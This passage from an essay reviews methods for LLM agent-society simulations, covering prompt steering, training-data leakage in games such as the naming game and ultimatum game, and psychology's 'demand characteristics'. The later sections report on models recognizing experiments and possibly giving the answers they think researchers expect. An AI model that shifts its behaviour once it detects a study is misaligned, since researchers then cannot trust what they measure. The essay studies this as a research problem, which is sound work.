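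So the passage matters, but it is harder to say that the agents were carrying it out, because nobody told them to believe the news. Followed literally, the passage would make believers harder to dissuade, but it would also make doubters harder to convince, and nearly all the agents start as doubters. Zhou and colleagues found that agents repeated the instruction word for word in their reasoning and then endorsed the news. Perhaps the mention of human bias cued them to play someone gullible.

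The reversed condition could have helped to test this, since in the rephrased runs the results without the passage were closer to the reversed condition than to the original. But the reversed prompt also omits the opening remark about humans, so it changes both the cue and the direction of the bias. The methods section describes this prompt differently again, as an instruction to avoid confirmation bias and stay objective.

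The original researchers' claim was also different, since their abstract, which Zhou and colleagues quote, emphasizes patterns related to the topic of the news and the agents' traits. Every agent received the same passage whatever the topic, so the passage can't by itself explain why one topic spread further than another, though it might have widened the gap. The quick rejection of scientific misinformation suggests that differences between topics persist without the passage. The re-run instead undermines any claim about how credulous the agents are in general.

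### The telephone game, with three instructions

In the telephone game, each agent passes a message to the next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, ran it with chains of 15 agents as one of seven tests of human-like bias. They used software to score how close each message was in meaning to the original, and counted a score below 0.74 as distortion. By that measure, 76% of the messages from GPT-3.5 chains were distorted, and none of those from GPT-4 chains. Human raters judged 45.5% of the GPT-3.5 messages and 9.5% of the GPT-4 messages to be distorted. Liu and colleagues concluded that agents transmit information more accurately than people do, but still have some tendency to distort it.

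Zhou and colleagues point out that the prompt asked agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". An accurate chain might therefore show only that the agents followed the instruction. The game is famous for distorting messages, so in this case the instruction works against the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

They re-ran the game with GPT-3.5 and three versions of the prompt. All three include the instruction to pass the message along "in your own words". The first adds "as accurately as possible", the second adds nothing, and the third adds "as inaccurately as possible". They ran each version five times on each of 20 texts, which gave 100 chains per version.

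Meaning decayed faster without the request for accuracy. The difference is 0.011 on the similarity scale (z = 4.165, P < 0.0001), and here the two statistics agree. If 0.011 is the extra loss at each step, as the form of the analysis suggests, it adds up to about 0.16 over 15 transmissions, a substantial loss on a scale where identical messages score 1.

Zhou and colleagues also report no statistically significant difference between chains with no added instruction and those ordered to be inaccurate (a coefficient of 0.044, z = 1.755, P = 0.079). This is weak support for the remarkable conclusion that agents with no added instruction distort a message as badly as agents trying to distort it. It means only that 100 chains per version did not establish a difference. The standard errors implied by the two comparisons differ almost tenfold, so the two coefficients probably don't measure the same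 thing. One may be a rate of decay and the other a constant gap.

The researchers describe the faster decay as a "natural propensity for cumulative distortion". But their neutral prompt isn't neutral, because it still asks agents to give the message in their own words, and a message that 15 agents in a row rephrase will probably lose some meaning. Removing that request as well would have been a fairer test of what agents do when nobody tells them how to treat the message, although many of them might then copy it.

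The choice of model also limits the result. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chains distorted their messages even when the agents were asked to be accurate. The highly faithful chains ran on GPT-4, which Zhou and colleagues did not re-test. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that the instruction made GPT-3.5 more accurate, but leaves open how much of GPT-4's accuracy depended on it. Even the version without steering would fail the audit's memory criterion, because each agent in the chain acts only once.

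### When an instruction is legitimate

Some instructions belong in the prompt, because a researcher who wants to know what happens in a group of biased people has to give the agents the bias somehow. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), by Timothy Rogers of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and colleagues, the agents tended strongly to produce accurate information and reached a consensus in line with the science. This limited their use for studying why people resist the scientific consensus on issues such as climate change. When the researchers prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, opinions fragmented.

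Here the bias is the experimental treatment, and the finding is the difference between the two conditions. The conclusion is that if agents favor information that fits their views, the group's opinions fragment. The prompt specifies the bias but not the fragmentation, which could even be emergent under the working definition if it depends on the agents exchanging views.

In the fake-news simulation, instructing agents to show the same bias raised average belief in a single claim. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but an instruction about individual bias doesn't seem to determine what the group will do.

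Zhou and colleagues accept much of this. They write that researchers do not violate minimal control when they program a human trait into their agents because it is part of what they are studying. They also exempt studies that only ask how a particular collection of machines behaves. These exemptions make the criterion more sensible but much harder to audit, because whether a sentence counts as steering now depends on what the researchers conclude from the run. An order to show confirmation bias is a fair assumption if they conclude that biased agents fragment, but an artifact if they conclude that agents, like people, are biased.

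The six model judges were not told to make this distinction. They saw the prompts and the goal, with exceptions that allowed personas, plain records of what other people did, and output formats. They would probably have flagged the second condition in the study by Rogers and colleagues. They would probably also accept "you are disagreeable" as a persona and reject "you should disagree" as a directive, though a model may well respond to both in the same way. Running the simulation with and without the sentence measures how much of the result depends on it, so there is no need to settle whether it is a persona or a directive.

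## The view that agents repeat results they have read

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection to the naming-game experiment is that the agents may be repeating what the model learned in training. Researchers have published on coordination games for decades, and the training data presumably includes much of that work. Agents that organize themselves would leave the same record of choices as agents that follow what the model learned about how such games usually go. Barrie and Törnberg call the two "observationally equivalent". A researcher who suspects that a sentence in the prompt produced a result can delete it and run the simulation again, but it is much harder to delete something the model learned in training.

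The general problem is data leakage, which occurs when the training data already contain the experiment or result that the simulation is supposed to produce on its own. Barrie and Törnberg think leakage is often manageable when researchers use language models to analyze data. It is worse in simulations of known social phenomena, because the pattern researchers hope to see is already in the literature.

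### Asking the models what they know

Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, including Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, to test whether the models recognized it. They queried each model ten times, each time asking whether the setup resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". GPT-4.1 marked the answers and the researchers checked its marks by hand.

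Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less accurate in predicting the global outcome, though many got it right. In the sample answer that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 doesn't use the term "naming game", but it predicts "rapid convergence to a single, repeated action".

The third result is weaker than it looks. An answer earned the mark if it predicted "a unique global equilibrium", but GPT-4.1's answer is about two players who settle on one action and stay with it. That prediction is correct for a pair but has little to do with how 24 agents come to agree. The first question is also leading, since asking a model whether something resembles a theory encourages it to find one.

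### The reply, step by step

Flint Ashery and colleagues begin their reply with this confusion between pairs and groups. They asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a population. All 40 times, the models answered that they had one opponent. The most capable models added that a population would change the best strategy, but they didn't think the prompt described one. Since nearly all research on the naming game concerns populations, the researchers conclude that the models were not relying on it. The evidence is modest because the prompt itself implies a single partner.

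Their second argument is stronger. GPT-4.1 had advised players to "lock in" to their first success, which would keep a population divided between names. But the groups agreed on a name, so the agents can't have been strictly following the strategy that models recommend when asked.

Third, committed minorities could overturn a convention, and fourth, some Llama-3.1 populations switched names without a committed minority. Neither result fits a fixed script, because the standard advice in a coordination game is to keep a convention that works.

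Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that a model can recognize a game and still take the prompt literally, without adding anything from its training. They admit that this is hard to test conclusively.

### Recalling an outcome and knowing how to play

These replies deal well with the idea that agents recalled a specific outcome, such as M beating Q. Later work by Flint and colleagues supplies an even better argument, because the outcome depends on group size, which the agents never see and so could not have matched to a remembered result. In simulations built from GPT-4o's recorded choice probabilities, agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African" as names. "African" won 63% of runs in the smallest groups plotted, then 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the groups grew.

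Knowing that such games end in agreement wouldn't be enough to produce agreement either. An agent still has to pick a letter, and that knowledge doesn't help it choose unless one letter stands out.

A model could have learned general habits of coordination from game theory or from ordinary writing about people, such as repeating what worked and switching when most partners use something else. Agents with those two habits would form conventions, and they would also give way to a committed minority once enough of their recent partners used the new name. The minority experiments therefore rule out a fixed script but are compatible with learned habits.

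Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may have learned to repeat a success, but say this would not be a problem because it is a natural inference from a prompt that rewards matching. That seems right for a claim about AI systems, and the agents' agreement still meets the working definition of emergence. The source of the habits matters more for a claim about people, because agents that coordinate because they have read how people coordinate are weak evidence for a theory of why people coordinate. Barrie and Törnberg note a similar problem with human subjects, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than other people do.

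### Payoffs that make the known result a mistake

Neither side changed the payoffs so that the remembered behavior would lose points, which was the obvious next test. Raad Bin Tareaf did this in August 2026 with SILICA, the test suite used in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. SILICA covers five games and compares the results with published human data. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models in 9,115 runs.

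SILICA has four versions of each game. The first is the standard one. The second has a new cover story and new labels for the actions, but the same payoffs. The third also shifts the numbers. In the fourth, the result known from human experiments is no longer the profitable one:

| Game | Known result | Altered payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation declines, and defection rises in the last round | Cooperating always pays more |
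| Naming game | The group agrees on a name | Players score by not matching |
| Ultimatum game | People refuse offers below about a third of the total | Refusing pays 40 points out of 100 |
| 11–20 game | The most common request is 17 | The bonus goes to the higher request |

(In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a number of points from 11 to 20 and receive it. Normally a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more.)

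The clearest sign of a remembered script comes from the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, players are tempted to defect in the last round because their partner cannot retaliate afterward. The altered payoffs give no incentive to defect in any round, yet Qwen3-32B, which never defected in the first nine rounds, defected in 32% of final rounds. A misreading of the payoffs should have produced earlier defections too. Three of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could assess showed this pattern.

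The naming-game result is harder to interpret. Bin Tareaf counts the fact that the finding "is not reversed" when the payoffs reward mismatching as evidence of convention formation. This makes the finding robust in one sense, but if agents kept agreeing when agreement lost them points, they were not responding to the incentive. Picking one of the ten names at random would have produced a mismatch nine times out of ten. Either a habit of matching learned in training or a failure to understand the rules would explain the result.

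### A fixed schedule of offers

In this ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 points, and normally both get nothing if the responder refuses. If the responder instead gets 40 points for refusing, it should refuse any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. A responder that imitates people would refuse offers below about a third of the total. The two rules differ only for offers between roughly 30 and 40. In the original design, seven of the nine models never received an offer in that range, because the proposer ran on the same model as the responder and didn't make one.

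Bin Tareaf therefore replaced the proposer with fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each offer. Every model faced the same offers under both the standard and the altered payoffs.

Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, placed its threshold where the incentive required. It is a small model and the only one in the study trained specifically to reason. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Its choices fitted the altered payoffs 98% of the time, compared with a median of 61% for all twelve models. In five others, a threshold appeared or moved when the payoffs changed.

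| Model | Threshold with standard payoffs | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |

Three more models did not move their thresholds. Two of these refused nearly every offer even in the standard game, where refusing earns nothing. The last three had no identifiable threshold with the altered payoffs. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted everything, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing.

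The count of one in twelve may be slightly harsh. Bin Tareaf seems to define the threshold as the highest offer that a model refuses, since Qwen3-32B, with a threshold of 30, refuses 30 and accepts 33. By that definition, Qwen2.5-7B refuses offers of 40 but loses nothing, because it also gets 40 by refusing. Its threshold would then be as good as R1-Distill's, though its individual choices may have been less consistent.

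Qwen3-32B's threshold of 30 looks more like an inaccurate response to the incentive than a memorized boundary, though Bin Tareaf calls it the clearest case of one because 30 is close to the human value. A model that was recalling the human result should show it in the standard game, where that result comes from, but Qwen3-32B had no threshold there and acquired one only when refusing became profitable. Qwen3-14B ended up with a threshold one step higher on the schedule, at 33, and Bin Tareaf treats that as a partial response to the payoffs.

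So the fixed offers provide little clean evidence of recall, but they show that many small models follow neither the payoffs nor the human script. An average refusal rate would hide this, because a model that accepts every offer would appear to follow the script and one that refuses every offer would appear to follow the payoffs.

SILICA also tests the assumption behind Barrie and Törnberg's questions. Bin Tareaf asked each model, outside the game, whether it recognized the experiment from the instructions, and found that recognition predicted none of the behavior. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result is a reason not to infer leakage from recognition alone, especially because recognition is so common. In the audit by Zhou and colleagues, six models correctly inferred a simulation's goal in 65.2% of cases.

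### Why the result may not carry over to larger models

All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf writes that the study does not establish how frontier models behave. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional mode for deliberating before they answer, and the one model trained to reason followed the incentive most closely. Frontier models generally reason before they answer, so they might well do better, but a single small model is weak evidence for that prediction.

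Model size alone doesn't help much with the extrapolation. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models came steadily closer to human choices in the 11–20 game. In the public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pool, final contributions fell from the whole endowment in the two smallest Qwen3 models to nothing in the largest, but in the Qwen2.5 family the larger model contributed more. A frontier model has probably retained more of the published literature than a small one, but it is also better at working out what the payoffs reward. When the payoffs change, the first advantage makes it more likely to repeat published results, and the second makes it more likely to adapt.

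### Newly invented games

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen as one solution. They doubt that this is practical, because the game would also have to be an interesting model of human behavior, and researchers would have to show that language models play it as people do.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, turns the idea into a prediction. Teo writes the choices of people and models in well-known games as

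human choice = textbook solution + δ

model choice = textbook solution

Here δ is the systematic human departure from the textbook answer, which Teo attributes to people's limited ability to compute. A model has no δ in a famous game because it retrieves the worked answer. In a new game it has to compute, so it should show a δ different from the human one. Before the test, researchers would search public training datasets to confirm that the game is absent, so that no one could later explain away the result by claiming the model had read about the game.

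Teo ran no experiment, and the evidence Teo collected fits the second equation poorly. In one study of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The textbook solution is to defect, so the model was further from it than people were.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) has since tested frontier models on games that are almost certainly new to them. The researchers wrote a program that generates two-player card games with betting, and selected 50 of them. In one, each player has three cards from a deck of eight, may pay to peek at an opponent's card, and loses points at the end for every king. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, played more than 40,000 matches. For 27 games, the researchers could compute the equilibrium, the strategy that a perfect opponent cannot exploit. Frontier models did as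 well against this strategy as perfect play would, while weaker models lost.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models, at least the strongest ones, can only retrieve strategies. It also counts against Teo's prediction that models would depart from the textbook solution in new games. Shadarevian and colleagues note that a new game rules out a memorized solution but not the transfer of general strategic knowledge. A model that can work out how to play an unfamiliar game might also still rely on memory in a familiar one. The matches are also weak evidence about societies, because each was a single deal between two opponents with directly opposed interests, who had nothing to coordinate on.

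Manning and Horton (2025) come closer to the comparison with people that Barrie and Törnberg wanted in *General Social Agents*. They defined 883,320 variants of the 11–20 game, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people each play one of those. Their agents ran on GPT-4o with prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning, mixed in proportions chosen to fit human choices in the original game. In the average new game, these agents gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without such prompts, and 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium prediction did.

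Recall of published results can't explain that success, because there were none to recall. But the agents needed both a theory in the prompt and human data from a related game. Manning and Horton also tested predictions of people's first choices. Such predictions can be correct without people influencing one another, so they can't show that a collective pattern among agents would match a human one.

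### Familiar experiments with invented content

An easier approach is to keep the structure of a known experiment and replace its content. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with classic psychology experiments, using single agents. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of human subjects go along with them. Bose scripted the other people's answers and, in the version with new content, replaced the lines with strings of symbols.

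Replacing the lines with symbols affected the two larger models very differently. When the prompt named the experiment and described the agent as someone who values group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines and 3.8% with symbols. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 96.7% to 85.8%. Llama's conformity therefore looks like recall of a particular experiment, while gpt-oss-120B seems to have drawn on something more general, possibly an abstract idea of what happens in conformity experiments. The comparison is imperfect because Llama made more mistakes than gpt-oss-120B on the symbols even without a group.

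Bose also found that familiarity with a result isn't enough for a model to reproduce it. The sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, is widely described, but gpt-oss-120B showed practically none of it, even when the prompt named the effect under study.

Invented content can also change the task. In anchoring experiments, an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's estimates of real quantities, but for invented quantities the model essentially repeated it. Bose acknowledges that this may be reasonable, since the number was the only information the model had. A difference between a model's results on the familiar and invented versions of an experiment therefore doesn't always measure memory.

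### Models trained only on old text

Barrie and Törnberg's other solution is strict control over the training data. That is impossible with commercial models, but some researchers now train models only on historical text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1930. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues present TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1913 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

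Agents running on either model could not have read about the naming game, which is much more recent. If they still formed conventions, they could not be recalling the experiments. They could still be drawing on general knowledge of coordination, because people wrote about customs and agreements long before 1913. The test would work only if the models were good enough to follow the rules and no modern text had slipped into their later training. Modern text is most likely to slip in when developers teach a model to follow instructions, and Luo and colleagues try to reduce this risk by restricting the example answers to vocabulary from their historical sources.

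## The view that agents act as they think the experimenter expects

A prompt can push agents toward a result even if it doesn't order that result or resemble any published experiment. Suppose a researcher assigns agents to two political parties, lets them talk, and then asks how warmly each feels toward the other side. A capable model could infer that the researcher is looking for polarization, and a model trained to be helpful might give polarized answers. Psychologists have long worried that human volunteers do the same, and some of their methods for detecting it can be applied to agents.

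### The good subject

The hypnosis researcher Martin Orne named this problem "demand characteristics." In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) defined them as the sum of the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to the subject. These cues can include campus rumors, the laboratory, and the procedure itself. For example, if subjects take the same test before and after a treatment, "even the dullest college student" knows that the researcher expects a change.

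Orne ran into the problem while looking for a task that people would refuse to do. Volunteers had to hand over their watches and received a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next, and they kept going for several hours. When asked afterwards, they said it must be an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group.

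Orne's explanation was that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and behave in ways that support it, largely without realizing they are doing so. If the purpose is too obvious, though, they may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

### Asking people, and asking them to fake it

Orne thought that every experiment has demand characteristics, so researchers have to measure them. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969), he called the comparison groups used for this purpose "quasi-controls".

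The simplest check is to ask subjects afterwards what they think the experiment was about, starting with an open question and not accepting "I don't know". The answers can mislead, because the experimenter and the subject both want to keep the data and so prefer to believe that the subject knew nothing. Subjects may also have worked out the hypothesis from their own behavior. Orne therefore recommended showing the materials to new people, explaining the procedure, and asking them the same questions without letting them do the task. They can also fill in the tests as if they had done it. If their answers resemble those of the real subjects, the cues alone could have produced the result.

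In the simulator design, some subjects fake the effect being studied. Orne told people who could not be hypnotized to act as if they were, and the experimenter didn't know who was pretending. The pretenders fooled even well-trained hypnotists. Behavior that they can match is not evidence of a hypnotic state, since the cues in the room are enough to produce it. This doesn't show that the hypnotized subjects were also faking, and Orne described the method as an approximation.

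Orne also tried changing the cues while keeping the treatment the same. Participants in two groups each spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. For one group, the session was made to look like a sensory deprivation study, with a red panic button among the props. The ten people in the other group were told they were control subjects and had no button. Neither group was deprived of sights or sounds, yet 13 of the 14 measures differed in the direction expected from sensory deprivation. Six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two.

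### A simulator for agent societies

Agents can serve as simulators, which fake the behavior they think the researcher expects. Suppose 30 agents discuss a policy and split into two hostile camps, and the researcher concludes that discussion polarized them. The simulators would be 30 agents with the same personas, rules and final questions, but they would receive no messages. Their prompt would add a sentence such as "Answer as you think the researchers expect a member of this group to answer after the discussion." If they also split into two camps of about the same size and hostility, the original result is no evidence that the discussion had any effect.

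The naming game should do well on this test. Isolated simulators may guess that the group is supposed to agree, but not which letter it will agree on, so they would probably choose different letters.

The method is much less useful when the treatment is text. In the re-run of Smallville, the treatment was a news article about swine flu. Orne could tell people about hypnosis without hypnotizing them, but telling an agent to act as if there were an epidemic gives it much the same information as the article. The simulator design therefore suits claims about interaction better than claims about what agents do with news.

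### When expectations distort a comparison

Demand doesn't always spoil an experiment. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, split the difference that a researcher observes between two conditions into parts:

observed effect = true effect + demand in condition 1 − demand in condition 0

If subjects shift their behavior by the same amount in both conditions, the last two terms cancel. The estimate is biased when the conditions suggest different expectations and subjects shift by different amounts. In a hypothetical example from de Quidt and colleagues, a person with $10 would naturally give $4 to a stranger whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. When the stranger knows, the giver guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. When the stranger doesn't know, the giver guesses that the experimenter wants selfishness and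 gives nothing. The researcher then reports a $5 effect that doesn't exist. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the treatment itself created the expectation.

The economist Daniel Zizzo argued in 2010 that experimenter demand is usually a problem only when it pushes subjects toward the behavior the hypothesis predicts. If subjects think the researcher wants the opposite and the predicted effect appears anyway, the evidence is stronger than it looks.

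### Putting bounds on the effect

Researchers rarely know how strongly an experiment's hidden cues influence subjects, so de Quidt and colleagues add explicit cues whose direction they know. In each condition, they tell some subjects that they expect people to do more than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. If these statements are at least as strong as the experiment's existing cues, the two groups' responses should lie on either side of what people would do without any cues about the experimenter's expectations.

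Call the average behavior after the two statements *high* and *low*. The true effect is smallest if condition 1 is really at its low value and condition 0 at its high value, and largest in the reverse case:

low₁ − high₀ ≤ true effect ≤ high₁ − low₀

Suppose that agents contribute to a shared pool, and a researcher claims that letting them gossip makes them more generous. With invented numbers, the average contributions out of 100 might be:

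| | "We expect less" | No statement | "We expect more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gossip | 64 | 70 | 75 |
| Without gossip | 46 | 50 | 55 |

The ordinary estimate is 70 − 50 = 20 points. The lower bound is 64 − 55 = 9 and the upper bound is 75 − 46 = 29, so the effect remains positive even if demand accounts for 11 of the 20 points. If each statement moved contributions by 15 points, the bounds would be −10 and 50, and the researcher could not tell whether gossip raises or lowers contributions.

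The method assumes that subjects, on average, act in line with the stated expectation rather than against it, which the "no statement" column helps to check. It also assumes that the statements outweigh the cues already present. This second assumption could fail when a famous result is well covered in a model's training data, because one sentence stating the opposite expectation may not outweigh that training.

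### How strongly people respond

De Quidt and colleagues tried this on eleven standard tasks with about 19,000 people online. With a weak statement ("We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will..."), people told that the researchers expected more differed from those told to expect less by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. The gap ranged from almost nothing in an unpaid effort task to 0.29 for the second player in a trust game. A stronger wording, which told subjects they would "do us a favor" by complying, widened the average gap to 0.6, and to more than 1 in the most sensitive task. Even with the stronger wording, the bounds on how much performance pay raises effort excluded zero.

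Other researchers have found even weaker demand effects. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. As de Quidt and colleagues describe it, one study of hiring told some participants to expect more interviews for candidates with white-sounding names, and others to expect the reverse. This information did not change the treatment effects, and even paying participants to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently induce demand effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

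These results are reassuring about online survey participants, but they may not apply to language models. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the possibility that participants failed to respond to the hints because they weren't paying attention. A language model's whole prompt feeds into its answer, including sentences a bored volunteer would skip, and its training rewarded it for following prompts. Models could easily be more sensitive to experimenter demand than people are.

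### How often models recognize an experiment

Zhou and colleagues ran something close to Orne's inquiry with fresh subjects. They gave six frontier models the instructions from published simulations and asked what was being studied. Three other model judgments then decided whether each answer was right. The models identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, with averages ranging from about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate depends far more on the type of study than on the model:

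| Type of study | Average recognition |
|---|---|
| Bargaining games | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
| Conformity | 84% |
| Polarization and echo chambers | 63% |
| Open-ended societies | 25% |
| Crowd movement | 8% |

Societies like Smallville score low partly because they have no single target phenomenon to name. Each of the last two rows has only ten studies.

In Zhou and colleagues' pilot review, five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, recognized 50.8% of the experiments. They take the higher rate among newer models as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. That's plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers chosen by different criteria, so the papers may account for some of the difference. Testing the newer models on those 39 papers would settle the question.

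The question was also more leading than Orne would have liked, since he began with a neutral question and became specific only much later. The model was asked to "identify whether it is a replication of some social experiments" and to name the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". More importantly, a model can name the phenomenon without identifying the hypothesis. Recognizing a public goods game reveals that the researcher is interested in contributions, but not whether the researcher hopes to see generosity or free-riding. A model can act as it thinks the researcher expects only if it has some idea of which result that is, and the 65.2% doesn't measure whether models do.

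An agent that recognizes what is being studied may not change its behavior. In Orne's first study of the question, only the subjects who could state the hypothesis showed the effect. But in Bin Tareaf and Bose's experiments, knowing what was being studied did not reliably lead models to produce the expected effect. To find out when it does, a researcher would have to tell some agents the hypothesis in one direction and others the opposite, as de Quidt and colleagues did with people.

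Hiding the purpose has a drawback too. The marketing researchers George Gui and Olivier Toubia pointed out in 2023 that when a prompt raises the price of one product, the model may respond as if other prices had also risen, because prices often move together in its training text. The simulated shoppers then respond to more than one change. One remedy is to tell the model that the store is varying the price as an experiment, but that reveals the design. Repeating the experiment with opposite expectations stated in the prompt would show whether the disclosure created a new bias.

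### The social-balance experiment

The best-known attempt to show that awareness changes an agent society comes from the same audit. It repeats the experiment in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024), which tested the old sociological idea that friendships and enmities settle into consistent patterns. A group of three is balanced if all three are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. A looser version of the theory also accepts three mutual enemies.

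In the original experiment, three agents each had a positive or negative view of each of the other two. These six views allow 2⁶ = 64 starting combinations, and Cisneros-Velarde ran each one ten times. In every round, an agent received a prompt describing how it and another agent each viewed the third, and had to say whether its new opinion of that other agent would be "negative or positive".

Zhou and colleagues argue that this reveals the theory, and they changed the experiment in three ways. They gave the agents names and personalities. They had the agents describe their opinions in their own words, which software converted into plus or minus signs. And they had the agents infer who liked whom from conversation instead of telling them. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. They conclude that the emergent balance "vanishes" when agents have to rely on social inference.

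Whether it vanishes depends on how often balance would occur by chance. If ties are mutual, so that each pair are either friends or enemies, there are eight possible patterns and the looser theory accepts five of them. Random ties would then be balanced 5/8 of the time, or 62.5%. On that count, the original agents did no better than coin flips. But if each direction is separate and the two must match, all three pairs match only 1/8 of the time, and the chance of balance is

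1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64 ≈ 7.8%

Cisneros-Velarde requires the two directions to match, so 7.8% is the right figure for the original. Zhou and colleagues don't state their matching rule, but they start from the same 64 one-way patterns, which suggests they kept the original rule. If so, the redesigned groups were balanced more than four times as often as chance would predict, and the balance has weakened but not vanished.

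Coin flips may be too easy a standard, though, because models tend to be friendly. If each one-way tie is positive with probability *q*, whatever the other ties are, the chance of balance is

q⁶ + 3q²(1 − q)⁴ + (1 − q)⁶

If agents liked each other member of their group 92% of the time, 61% of groups would be balanced, and if they did so 84% of the time, 35% would be. A modest drop in friendliness could therefore produce both of the headline figures even if no agent took into account whether its friends got along. Consistent with this, Cisneros-Velarde found that most of the balanced groups from the Llama 3 models consisted entirely of friends.

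### A baseline that mixes six experiments

The 60.7% baseline is doubtful because it appears to be an average over six versions of the prompt that gave very different results. Cisneros-Velarde tested these versions, which varied the word for a tie (relationship, appraisal or opinion) and which ties the agent saw. With Llama 3 70B, the share of balanced groups ranged from 18.75% to 100% across the versions. The average of the six is 60.73%, exactly the baseline that Zhou and colleagues report, and no whole number of runs out of 640 gives that figure.

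The prompt they print as the original comes from only one of those versions, the one that scored 18.75%. Compared with that version, the redesign *raised* the share of balanced groups, to 34.4%. This doesn't prove that hiding the theory promotes balance, since the redesign changed several other things. But because the direction of the change depends on which version is the baseline, the comparison can't support a strong conclusion about awareness.

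The sample is also smaller than it looks, because Cisneros-Velarde set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so ten runs from the same starting point should come out nearly the same. Five of the six percentages are in fact multiples of 1/64. If each condition has only 64 independent observations, the drop from 60.7% to 34.4% would still be statistically significant, but its margin of error would be much wider than Zhou and colleagues report.

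### What the ablation removed

Zhou and colleagues also tested each change on its own. Letting agents answer in their own words made almost no difference. Adding personalities reduced the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and the change meant to keep agents unaware reduced it by 26 points.

The last figure is nearly the whole drop. If Zhou and colleagues tested each change alone, unawareness was enough to account for it. But they call the variants "incremental", which suggests that they added one change after another. In that case, the 26 points include the 14 from personalities, and unawareness contributed only about 12.

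In either case, the change hid the theory but also removed information. The original prompt stated who liked whom, while agents given the new one had to work it out from conversation. An agent that doesn't know its two friends hate each other can't resolve the conflict, whether or not it has heard of balance theory. The same lack of information would lower the balance in a group of people too.

The evidence that these agents recognized the theory is weak. All six frontier models identified the experiment, but the agents ran on Llama 3 70B, which was not one of the six. Cisneros-Velarde searched that model's 230,400 explanations for the term "social balance" and found it in three. The word "dissonance", which balance theorists use for the discomfort of an inconsistent set of ties, appeared in 13.8% of responses in the version where every group became balanced, but in none in another version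 where 87.5% of groups became balanced. Zhou and colleagues report that agents often invoked the theory explicitly in their reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely "social balance" appeared.

In the redesigned experiment, an agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the tension and stayed friends with both. That may be what Llama does when nothing in the prompt suggests that it should take sides. To check, a researcher could present the same facts about who likes whom as office gossip, then tell some groups that the experimenters expect people to take sides and tell others that they expect people to stay neutral. Both sets of groups would have the same information about the relationships, so any difference in behavior would come from the stated expectation.

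### How models differ from human subjects

Some of Orne's checks work better on models than on people. People who take part in his inquiry with fresh subjects cannot then be used in the real experiment, because they have already thought about its purpose. A model can guess the hypothesis in one call and play the game in another, with no memory of the first. The researcher can compare the guess with the behavior for the same prompt and persona, and repeat both as often as the budget allows.

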